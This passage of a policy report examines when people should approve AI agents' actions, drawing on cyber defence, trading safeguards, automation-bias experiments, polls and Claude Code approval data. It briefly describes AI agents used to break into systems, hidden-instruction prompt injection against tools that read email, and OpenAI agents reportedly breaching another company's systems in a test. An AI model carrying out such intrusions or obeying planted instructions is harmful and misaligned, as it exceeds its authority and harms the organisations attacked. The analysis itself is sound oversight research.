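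OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". If the safety layer worked through software, it could block some uses, whereas Anthropic's limits only prohibited them. Amodei's criticism is poor evidence of how much protection the deal provides, because he was describing a rival's agreement during a bitter dispute and Judge Lin's account of the facts does not give the agreement's wording.

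Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. They filed it in a personal capacity, so it isn't evidence of their employers' positions or contract terms.

A defense contract with few restrictions doesn't require a company to loosen its civilian products. An "any lawful use" clause gives rights to the Pentagon, and the company can still sell the same model to a hospital on stricter terms. Anthropic kept military and civilian terms separate before the dispute. The commercial version of Claude had safeguards that could intervene when they detected harmful activity, while the monitoring in Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. Commercial customers also faced more usage restrictions. A smaller firm might find it too expensive to maintain two versions.

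The changes contractors described in court also concerned products for the government. Trade associations said some of their members would have to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep their Pentagon contracts. It is unclear whether any supplier has relaxed usage rules or approval settings for civilian customers because of its defense terms.

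## Cyber defense and securities trading as civilian comparisons

In civilian cyber defense and securities trading, software already acts too fast for people to approve each step. Security programs cut intruders off from company networks, and trading programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Both fields rely on preset limits and automatic stops where prior approval would take too long. Trading firms automated to make money, years before the White House wrote its AI policies. In cyber defense, officials now tell civilian organizations to automate because attackers have become faster, which is close to the military argument.

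### The attacks of autumn 2026

An agentic offensive framework is software that lets an AI model carry out the stages of a break-in. Security testers used such tools to probe systems for weaknesses, and criminals then adopted them. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 "a marked rise" since September in attacks using these tools. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

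American agencies described the same trend. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, reported "numerous" incidents affecting federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order told agencies to use the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

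These warnings show that the attacks are widespread, but not how many succeed. Constantin (2026) notes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI named no victims. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

### What officials want defenders to automate

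President Trump's national cyber strategy, released in March 2026, calls for a more aggressive stance toward adversaries, faster adoption of AI in network defense and more reliance on private companies, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). The administration also promised companies new incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). That would give civilian firms a role in fighting hostile hackers, but the strategy doesn't require them to accept it. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, written for universities and colleges, finds no new regulatory obligations for EDUCAUSE members.

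The FBI's December advice is more specific and describes a form of preset limit. Because automated attacks move much faster than human ones, the FBI wants "core containment actions", such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to run automatically. Staff review the activity afterward.

In the same notice, the FBI asks for more human approval of other software. An attacker can trick an AI tool by hiding instructions in an email, invoice or customer message that the tool reads. The FBI therefore wants organizations to build such tools so that they cannot make payments, modify records or change system settings "without human validation". This advice would apply to a retailer's refund agent, which reads customers' complaints and pays out money. A $100 limit on each refund would reduce the loss from a trick, but following the FBI's advice would also require human approval.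 The advice isn't binding, but it shows that officials can take machine-speed attacks seriously and still want people to authorize what a civilian agent does.

CISA gives people a larger role in containment than the FBI does. It tells organizations to designate users who will perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A technician could then disconnect a server at 3 a.m. without waiting for a director's approval. Software could do it sooner, but the technician might notice that the server was running payroll.

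British officials are also divided between ambition and caution. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, is planning a national system for "machine-speed cyber defence". The plan applies a security agency's argument for speed directly to civilian networks. Computer Weekly reports that the system's AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention.

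In September the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, warned that organizations can't yet rely on defense by agents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that attack and defense are different kinds of work. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in succeeds, but a defender's software often gets no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. A bad firewall rule can stop a business as effectively as an intruder can. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

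In guidance on agents in general, the NCSC and its partners in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly warn that problems are harder to spot when software acts faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An NCSC summary in New Business advises organizations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that American agencies have also published ten voluntary practices for responding to rogue AI agents.

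### One laptop or a hospital's whole network

Chismon's general caution still allows some automation. The NCSC suggests judging each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies those five tests to two actions that a hospital's security software might take.

| Test | Isolating one office laptop | Shutting down the hospital's network |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One employee | Every ward |
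| Impact | An hour's lost work | Staff lose access to records and test results |
| Criticality | Colleagues can take over the work | Treatment may depend on the network |
| Predictability | Technicians have done it many times | Connected equipment may fail in unexpected ways |
| Reversibility | Someone reconnects the laptop in minutes | Restarting may take days, and some patients may already have come to harm |

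The difference can also be put as a calculation. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the extra damage an intruder does while a person checks, and W the cost of cutting off a healthy system by mistake. If the person would always decide correctly, acting automatically costs less on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + D)

Suppose isolating the laptop by mistake costs $200, and waiting for a person during a real attack costs $50,000. The software should then act whenever the probability of a real attack is above about 0.4%, so it should act even if only one alarm in 200 is real. For the whole network, suppose a mistake costs $4 million and waiting costs $1 million. The software should then act only if the probability is above 80%. Harm to patients is hard to express in dollars, which is a further reason to have a person decide.

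Small actions can add up to a large one. If a faulty update made the software flag every laptop as compromised, it could isolate 3,000 of them one at a time and halt the hospital's work without ever "shutting down the network". The hospital therefore needs to limit the total number of machines isolated as well as each action. It might let the software isolate 20 machines an hour and require a person to approve any more.

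Defensive software has caused disruption on a much larger scale. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

### How much speed the attacks require

The NCSC's November finding weakens the case for automated response. Its officials wrote that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" the officials had seen. CISA also found that the new tools added speed and scale without changing attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. A hospital that repairs a flaw in August doesn't have to respond within seconds when an agent looks for it in October. Much of attackers' speed advantage is therefore a reason to do maintenance sooner, which doesn't require giving software more authority.

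Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks are also noisy, which makes them easier for defenders to notice. But the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier, and its finding covers only the attacks it knows about. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) already described a further leap.

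Good security practice also takes time and carries risk. Many organizations have old systems that nobody has maintained for years, and an agent can find a forgotten access key in minutes. Johnson notes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the autumn's outages in the United States. An organization partway through its repairs still has good reason to let software revoke a stolen password at once, but much less reason to hand its whole defense to an agent.

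Little of this argument comes from the American AI policy documents. The R Street Institute, a think tank, lists a pilot project and guidance on security risks among the main cyber provisions of the 2024 national security memorandum. The FBI based its December recommendation on the speed of the attacks themselves.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Securities trading went through a similar shift without a military opponent. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the New York Stock Exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Firms wanted to reach a good price before their rivals. The SEC also encouraged automation with 2005 rules that protected only quotes available for immediate automatic execution. This competition resembles Boyd's contest between pilots, but it had commercial causes and began more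 than a decade before the NSCAI commissioners warned about machine speeds.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It traces the crash partly to a large investor that began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. on a day when prices were already falling.

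A person had authorized the sale, and software determined how to carry it out. The software was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Other firms' programs rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the software sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken more than five hours, with people doing some of the trading and the software also taking price and time into account.

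At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds. The exchange had set the conditions for the pause in advance, so nobody had to decide on it at the time. When trading resumed, futures prices stabilized and then began to recover.

Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard and kept falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later canceled those trades, but they did not cancel trades below that threshold, such as a sale at 55% below the earlier price.

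The crash had another suspected cause besides the investor's sale. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. The cause of the crash remains in some dispute, but either way the five-second pause is evidence that an automatic stop can work before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

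### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled a large share of American stock orders, lost control of its own software. According to the SEC's 2013 enforcement order, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers before trading on August 1. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

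When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer detected when a customer's order was complete and so kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders triggered the fault, and Knight sent more than four million orders to the market, about 1,500 a second. The firm traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

Supervision with a veto offers little protection when the supervisors don't know what to stop. Knight's staff had opportunities to intervene. Before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

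Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it had not connected that limit to an automatic control on the firm's total exposure. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have revealed the fault almost at once.

### Limits, halts and the market access rule

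The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule of November 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's system must check it against preset limits. It must reject orders that would:

- take a customer past its credit limit or the broker past its own capital limit
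- have a price or size outside set bounds, or appear to be duplicates
- break rules that the broker must satisfy before entering an order

Suppose a customer has a limit of $5 million and already has $4.8 million in orders outstanding. If its software submits another for $300,000, the broker's system rejects it in a fraction of a second. No employee needs to see the order, although an employee had to set the limit. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

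After the flash crash, regulators also introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far, and in 2013 they began replacing these with price bands. For a large company's share with a recent average price of $50, a 5% band normally allows trades between $47.50 and $52.50. If the market for that share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Separate halts apply to the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close.

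These arrangements return some decisions to people. During a five-minute halt, a firm can check its software, cancel its orders or find out whether bad news explains the fall. But halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds whose prices had diverged from the value of the shares they held.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The rule, which requires firms to set limits, was in force on the day of the failure but didn't prevent the loss because Knight's limits were badly designed.

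### What makes preset limits workable

Preset limits suit trading partly because a firm can measure the harm as it happens. A broker's computer can track the number and value of the firm's shares second by second. Knight's limit failed because nobody had connected it to the right total, though doing so was technically possible.

Reversibility also matters, although trades are less reversible than they seem. Exchanges can cancel extreme errors, and a firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, usually at a financial loss that someone can later repay. When security software isolates a laptop, the action is easier to reverse than when it shuts down a hospital's network.

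A good limit also needs a clear way to stop. When an exchange pauses trading, investors keep their shares and cash, though they may be unable to sell when they need to. But in the hospital, stopping everything could be the most harmful option.

Finally, a particular firm has to answer for the result. The market access rule makes the broker responsible for checking orders, even when a customer's software created them. Knight bore its own trading losses, which gave other brokers a strong reason to review their limits. Liability doesn't guarantee good design, but without it the people who set the limits can leave others to pay for their mistakes.

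### An agent that decides benefit claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and normally rejects 200 of them. It lets an agent decide the claims alone, with an automatic stop if rejections rise above 25%. A fault then makes the agent reject everyone with a hyphenated surname, about 30 people a day, 24 of whom should have received the benefit. Rejections rise from 20% to only 22.4%, so the stop never triggers. After 60 working days, 1,440 people have wrongly lost money.

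The office can count rejections as easily as a broker counts shares, but a count doesn't show which rejections are wrong. To find those, the office would need appeals, which many people never file, or a person to read a sample of the cases. Comparing rejection rates between groups could also help, but only if someone thought to group the cases by surname.

Back payments can return the money but not a tenancy that the claimant lost while she waited, so the decision can only be partly reversed, and it becomes less reversible each week. Reviewers checking planned samples would have to find the fault within days to help her much.

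Stopping the agent is harder than pausing a market. If the office switches it off, correct approvals stop along with wrongful rejections, and people who qualify wait for their money. The office would need staff ready to take over, or a rule that existing payments continue until someone reviews the case.

Liability is the weakest of the four conditions. Knight lost money through its own mistake, but the benefits office saves money when it wrongly rejects a claim, unless the claimant appeals. Courts may order the office to pay what it owed, but the law often makes it hard to recover damages from a government for harm caused by the delay. The office therefore has much less financial reason than a broker to find its own errors.

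Approvals come closer to meeting the conditions. If the agent wrongly approves a $300 payment, the office bears the loss, and it can cap the amount per claim and the total per day. The office could let the agent approve small, routine claims within those limits and have a person decide every rejection, much as California requires of health insurers. At 200 rejections a day and 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours of staff time a day.

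## Experiments and surveys on speed, review and public expectations

Requiring a person to decide every rejected benefit claim protects claimants only if that person checks the agent's work, even when claims pile up. In experiments, people under time pressure often rely more on AI advice. Researchers have not consistently found that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice, and people accept a lot of wrong advice even when they have plenty of time. In surveys, most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety rules, but that doesn't mean they want a person to approve each action an agent takes.

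### Identifying airplanes with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and the participant could switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and made its answers right or wrong at random. Participants switched 23% of the time.

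Each person played five easier rounds and then five harder ones, in which the time limit fell from ten seconds to seven. In the harder rounds, switching rose by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by 4.1 points when it was a human, so participants relied more on both kinds of adviser.

The time limit may not have caused the increase, because the harder rounds also hid more of the airplane and always came last, when people may have been tired. Switching also isn't always a mistake, since someone who couldn't see the tail had good reason to listen to advice.

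The estimated chance of switching to an AI's answer was highest, at 25%, for people with a middling background in AI, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A one-hour introduction to AI may therefore not make an office's reviewers more careful, although Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets switched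 their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the comparison group hardly responded to that information.

The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct AI answers in about 45% of trials.

Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but the comparison with the public can't establish this. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The comparison of errors also leaves out the harder rounds, so it doesn't show whether cadets stay careful when they have less time. The cadets were working for a few bonus points in a course, and officers in a war may behave differently.

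Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target from Lavender. They think Israel's rules of engagement, which reflected how much confidence commanders required, better explain how the system was used. If they are right, more careful officers would not have solved the problem, because they were applying a standard set by their commanders.

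### Time limits in other kinds of work

Experiments that change only the time limit give clearer evidence. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their own answers in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% after ten seconds.

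Much of this extra reliance was sensible, because people's first answers were worse after a short look and they had more mistakes to correct. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the researchers could easily have missed a real increase. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer cut participants' accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look.

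Participants working with the system were right 78.9% of the time, well below the system's own 92.3%. They missed some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. This result counts against the assumption that adding a person always makes a decision safer. However, the participants probably had little experience of matching faces, and they could no longer see the faces when the system's answer appeared.

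Trained staff also rely more on AI when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely).

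Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%, both with and without the countdown. But these mistakes were larger under the countdown, missing the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. With so few cases, the difference in size is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues add that in practice pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown may not imitate well.

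In the same experiment, the AI made the professionals' estimates more accurate on average, but it moved them to the wrong side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing 38 times and to the right side 29 times. A benefits office could have a similar problem if an agent's income estimates were good on average but worst near the eligibility limit.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that time pressure barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers from an AI. They gave 485 people reasoning puzzles that lead most readers to an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI chat, which sometimes confidently gave that wrong answer. Among those who consulted it and received a wrong answer, 74.6% followed that answer with unlimited time and 72.3% with 30 seconds.

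Time pressure did make people worse at the puzzles. Without AI, they solved 46.9% with no time limit and 32.6% with one. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports a similar drop in accuracy, from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure, mostly because screeners missed more of the items they were looking for. Hurried reviewers may therefore try just as hard to check an AI's work but catch fewer errors.

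In another experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid participants a small sum for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong AI answers that participants rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants received both the payments and the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more. A clerk who approves refunds rarely gets such feedback. Planting errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend, could provide some if the clerk soon learned whether they had caught them.

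Experience offers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues did not vary the time available, so a tighter deadline can't account for these errors.

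### Why more time may not be enough

Some evidence links longer deliberation to more reliance on advice, contrary to the usual worry about speed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine staff, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept an AI's recommendation. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes thought for longer but tended to defer more to wrong advice. With extra time, people may talk themselves out of a correct first answer.

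Whether people start a task with or without AI also matters. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. With only 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone did better. A claims reviewer with enough time might therefore do better to read the file before seeing the agent's recommendation. However, Zhi and colleagues graded essays and did not test whether anyone caught an AI's errors.

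The effects of hurrying may also outlast the deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people who had worked under time pressure performed about the same later in the session, after the pressure was removed. If habits form this quickly at work, people who rush their reviews in the morning may not return to careful review in the afternoon, even when they have more time. The paper also reports that overreliance on the AI rose only marginally under pressure when its advice came after the person's own decision.

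In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of an AI tool for answering questions about research papers, one participant said the short time limit made them depend more on the AI and spend less time checking its results. The tool was also slow, which made the limit tighter.

The experiments partly support Hill and Gerras's forecast that hurried officers will accept AI recommendations without proper scrutiny. When time is short, people usually rely on AI a little more, and their own judgment gets worse. But slowing a system down would not by itself make reviewers catch its errors, since people with unlimited time followed wrong advice about three times out of four in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. None of these experiments followed paid reviewers through months of real cases, where boredom, targets and fear of blame could make them either more careful or less.

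### Rival countries and autonomous weapons

Americans are more willing to build AI weapons when they imagine a rival doing so. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 poll in which 30% supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit Eric Schmidt founded to continue the NSCAI's work, found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% favored it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion again shifted when the question mentioned another country working on them.

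A follow-up question about a rival prompts people to reconsider the answer they just gave, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people different wordings. The question also measures only support for having a weapon. A person could want the United States to match China's drones and still insist that an officer approve every target.

Randomized experiments suggest that reliability matters a great deal to public support for autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying what they read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but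 the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Both versions included an enemy, so the experiment can't show how support changes when no threat is mentioned.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* similarly found that Americans' views of autonomous weapons depend heavily on whether they believe the weapons make more errors than systems with human operators. If the technology improves, public resistance could weaken even without arguments about China. That would fit the common-cause account better than the spillover account.

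An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, did vary arguments about an arms race. Some respondents read a news article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China, while others read about the dangers of the race. But every respondent, including those who read no article, first learned that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can compare arguments about the race but can't measure the effect of mentioning one.

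Opinions about autonomous weapons are also a poor guide to opinions about other AI. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) points out that someone may oppose an autonomous weapon because it is a weapon, not because it is autonomous. That person might be happy to let software book flights unsupervised.

### An experiment on civilian agents

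The way a short text frames AI can change support for regulating civilian AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's environmental impact. A positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI adoption, although the message was not about security.

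There appears to be no published experiment that randomly mentions a race with China and then asks whether a person should approve a civilian agent's actions. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Everyone could read about an agent that decides health insurance claims, with one of three introductions chosen at random:

- a description of the agent alone
- the same description, plus a rival insurer that settles claims faster
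- the same description, plus a warning that China is adopting AI faster than the United States

Participants would then choose between prior approval, supervision with a veto, preset limits and no human authorization, once for a routine payment and once for the refusal of an operation. If the warning about China reduced support for prior approval more than mention of the rival insurer did, this would be evidence that security language has an effect beyond that of ordinary competition.

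The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For a fall from 70% to 65%, n is about 1,370, or roughly 4,100 people in all. Afterward, researchers could give participants a working agent and $20 to spend through it, and record who turned off the approval prompts. They could also repeat the experiment with insurance managers, regulators and software engineers, who have more influence over such settings than the public does.

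### What Americans say about speed and safety rules

In a 2025 survey for Gallup and SCSP, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep its safety and data protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

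Other pollsters have found much the same with different wording, including questions that mention China:

- In December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), reporting a Fox News poll.
- In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter regulation even if it might cost the United States its lead over China, as Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports for the polling firm Change Research.
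- In June 2026, 1,007 likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

The last of these pollsters campaigns on AI safety. So does the Future of Life Institute (2025), which found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Advocacy groups may choose questions that suit their cause. But Gallup's partner grew out of the commission that warned against trying to defend at machine speed without AI, and its results were just as favorable to safety rules.

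People who want rules may also worry about foreign threats. Gallup's work with SCSP also found that 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports wide support for leading the world in AI. Many Americans evidently see no contradiction between leading in AI and regulating it. The wish for regulation also exists on both sides of the race, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

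These questions are about how fast companies develop AI, not how fast an agent acts or who approves its actions. The same is true of the Pew Research Center (2026) survey of June 22 to 28, which asked how important it is for the United States to lead in AI and whether the United States or China is more advanced. A person could want strict testing of new models and still let an agent pay the electricity bill without asking for approval.

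Questions about particular decisions are more useful. In a December 2022 Pew survey of Americans, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% were in favor, while 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatment. These answers suggest that people wanted a human to make important decisions about them. Most people had hardly used a chatbot then, let alone an agent, so the figures may be out of date. It is also unclear whether people feel as strongly about benefit claims or loans, or how many want a human to approve each target a weapon attacks.

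### From opinions to approval settings

People can tell a pollster that humans should approve what AI does without having to review anything themselves. If their own agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and each request takes 15 seconds to read, reading them takes ten minutes a day. Many users might then turn the prompts off or approve everything without reading it. Logs of what agent users do are better evidence of this than polls.

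Use of AI and distrust of it can also grow together. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, even as young adults adopted the technology (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that the use of AI and people's self-reported knowledge of it rose significantly in a year. A company that looked only at its sales might therefore wrongly conclude that customers were content with its approval settings.

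People with opinions about human approval often don't control an agent's approval settings. A patient may want a doctor to review every refusal of care, but the insurer configures the agent, and the patient may not know the agent exists. Public opinion then affects the settings only if patients complain, change insurers or persuade legislators to act.

National averages can also obscure changes among the few people who control these settings. Suppose one adult in 1,000 writes rules for AI agents or chooses their default settings, and support for prior approval in that group falls from 80% to 30%. National support would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. A poll of 1,007 voters with a 4.2-point margin of error would probably include just one of these people and could not detect the change. Even the 11-point shift among young adults between 2025 and 2026 would move the national average by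 only about two points, since they make up roughly a fifth of adults.

Professional groups can differ sharply from the public. In Kahn and colleagues' comparison, the public agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans by a margin of 26.6 percentage points, while the cadets disagreed by 6.9 points. The cadets were more cautious than the public, but engineers under pressure to release a product could be less cautious.

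*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race of unknown length. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on early moves, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The participants were not real developers, and the game left out lawsuits and angry customers. But a software company that sees a competitor remove its approval prompts is in a similar position, and it might remove its own even if public support for human approval had not changed.

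## How people supervise AI agents in practice

Programmers are no longer requiring prior approval for much of what their AI agents do. Many let an agent work without asking and step in when they notice a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their coding agents to ask for approval less often, citing tired reviewers, safety and productivity. Records of how people supervise agents in other kinds of work are scarce. State officials have begun to press for more oversight, mainly because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

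### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file, though users could switch these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

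Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic's researchers conclude that people move from approving each action to watching the work and intervening, which is a shift from prior approval to supervision with veto.

The figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as the researchers acknowledge, and harder tasks need more correction. A user who interrupts an agent also may not have been watching it, and may simply have come back from lunch and seen that it had gone wrong. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

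Other companies build agents on Claude through Anthropic's public programming interface. In a sample of 998,481 actions by these agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks and 67% for those on highly complex ones. Of all actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Several features of the sample limit what these percentages can show:

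- Anthropic sampled actions, not agents, so an agent that edits 500 files counts far more than one that makes a single payment.
- Claude did the classifying, and it sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit.
- The researchers couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.
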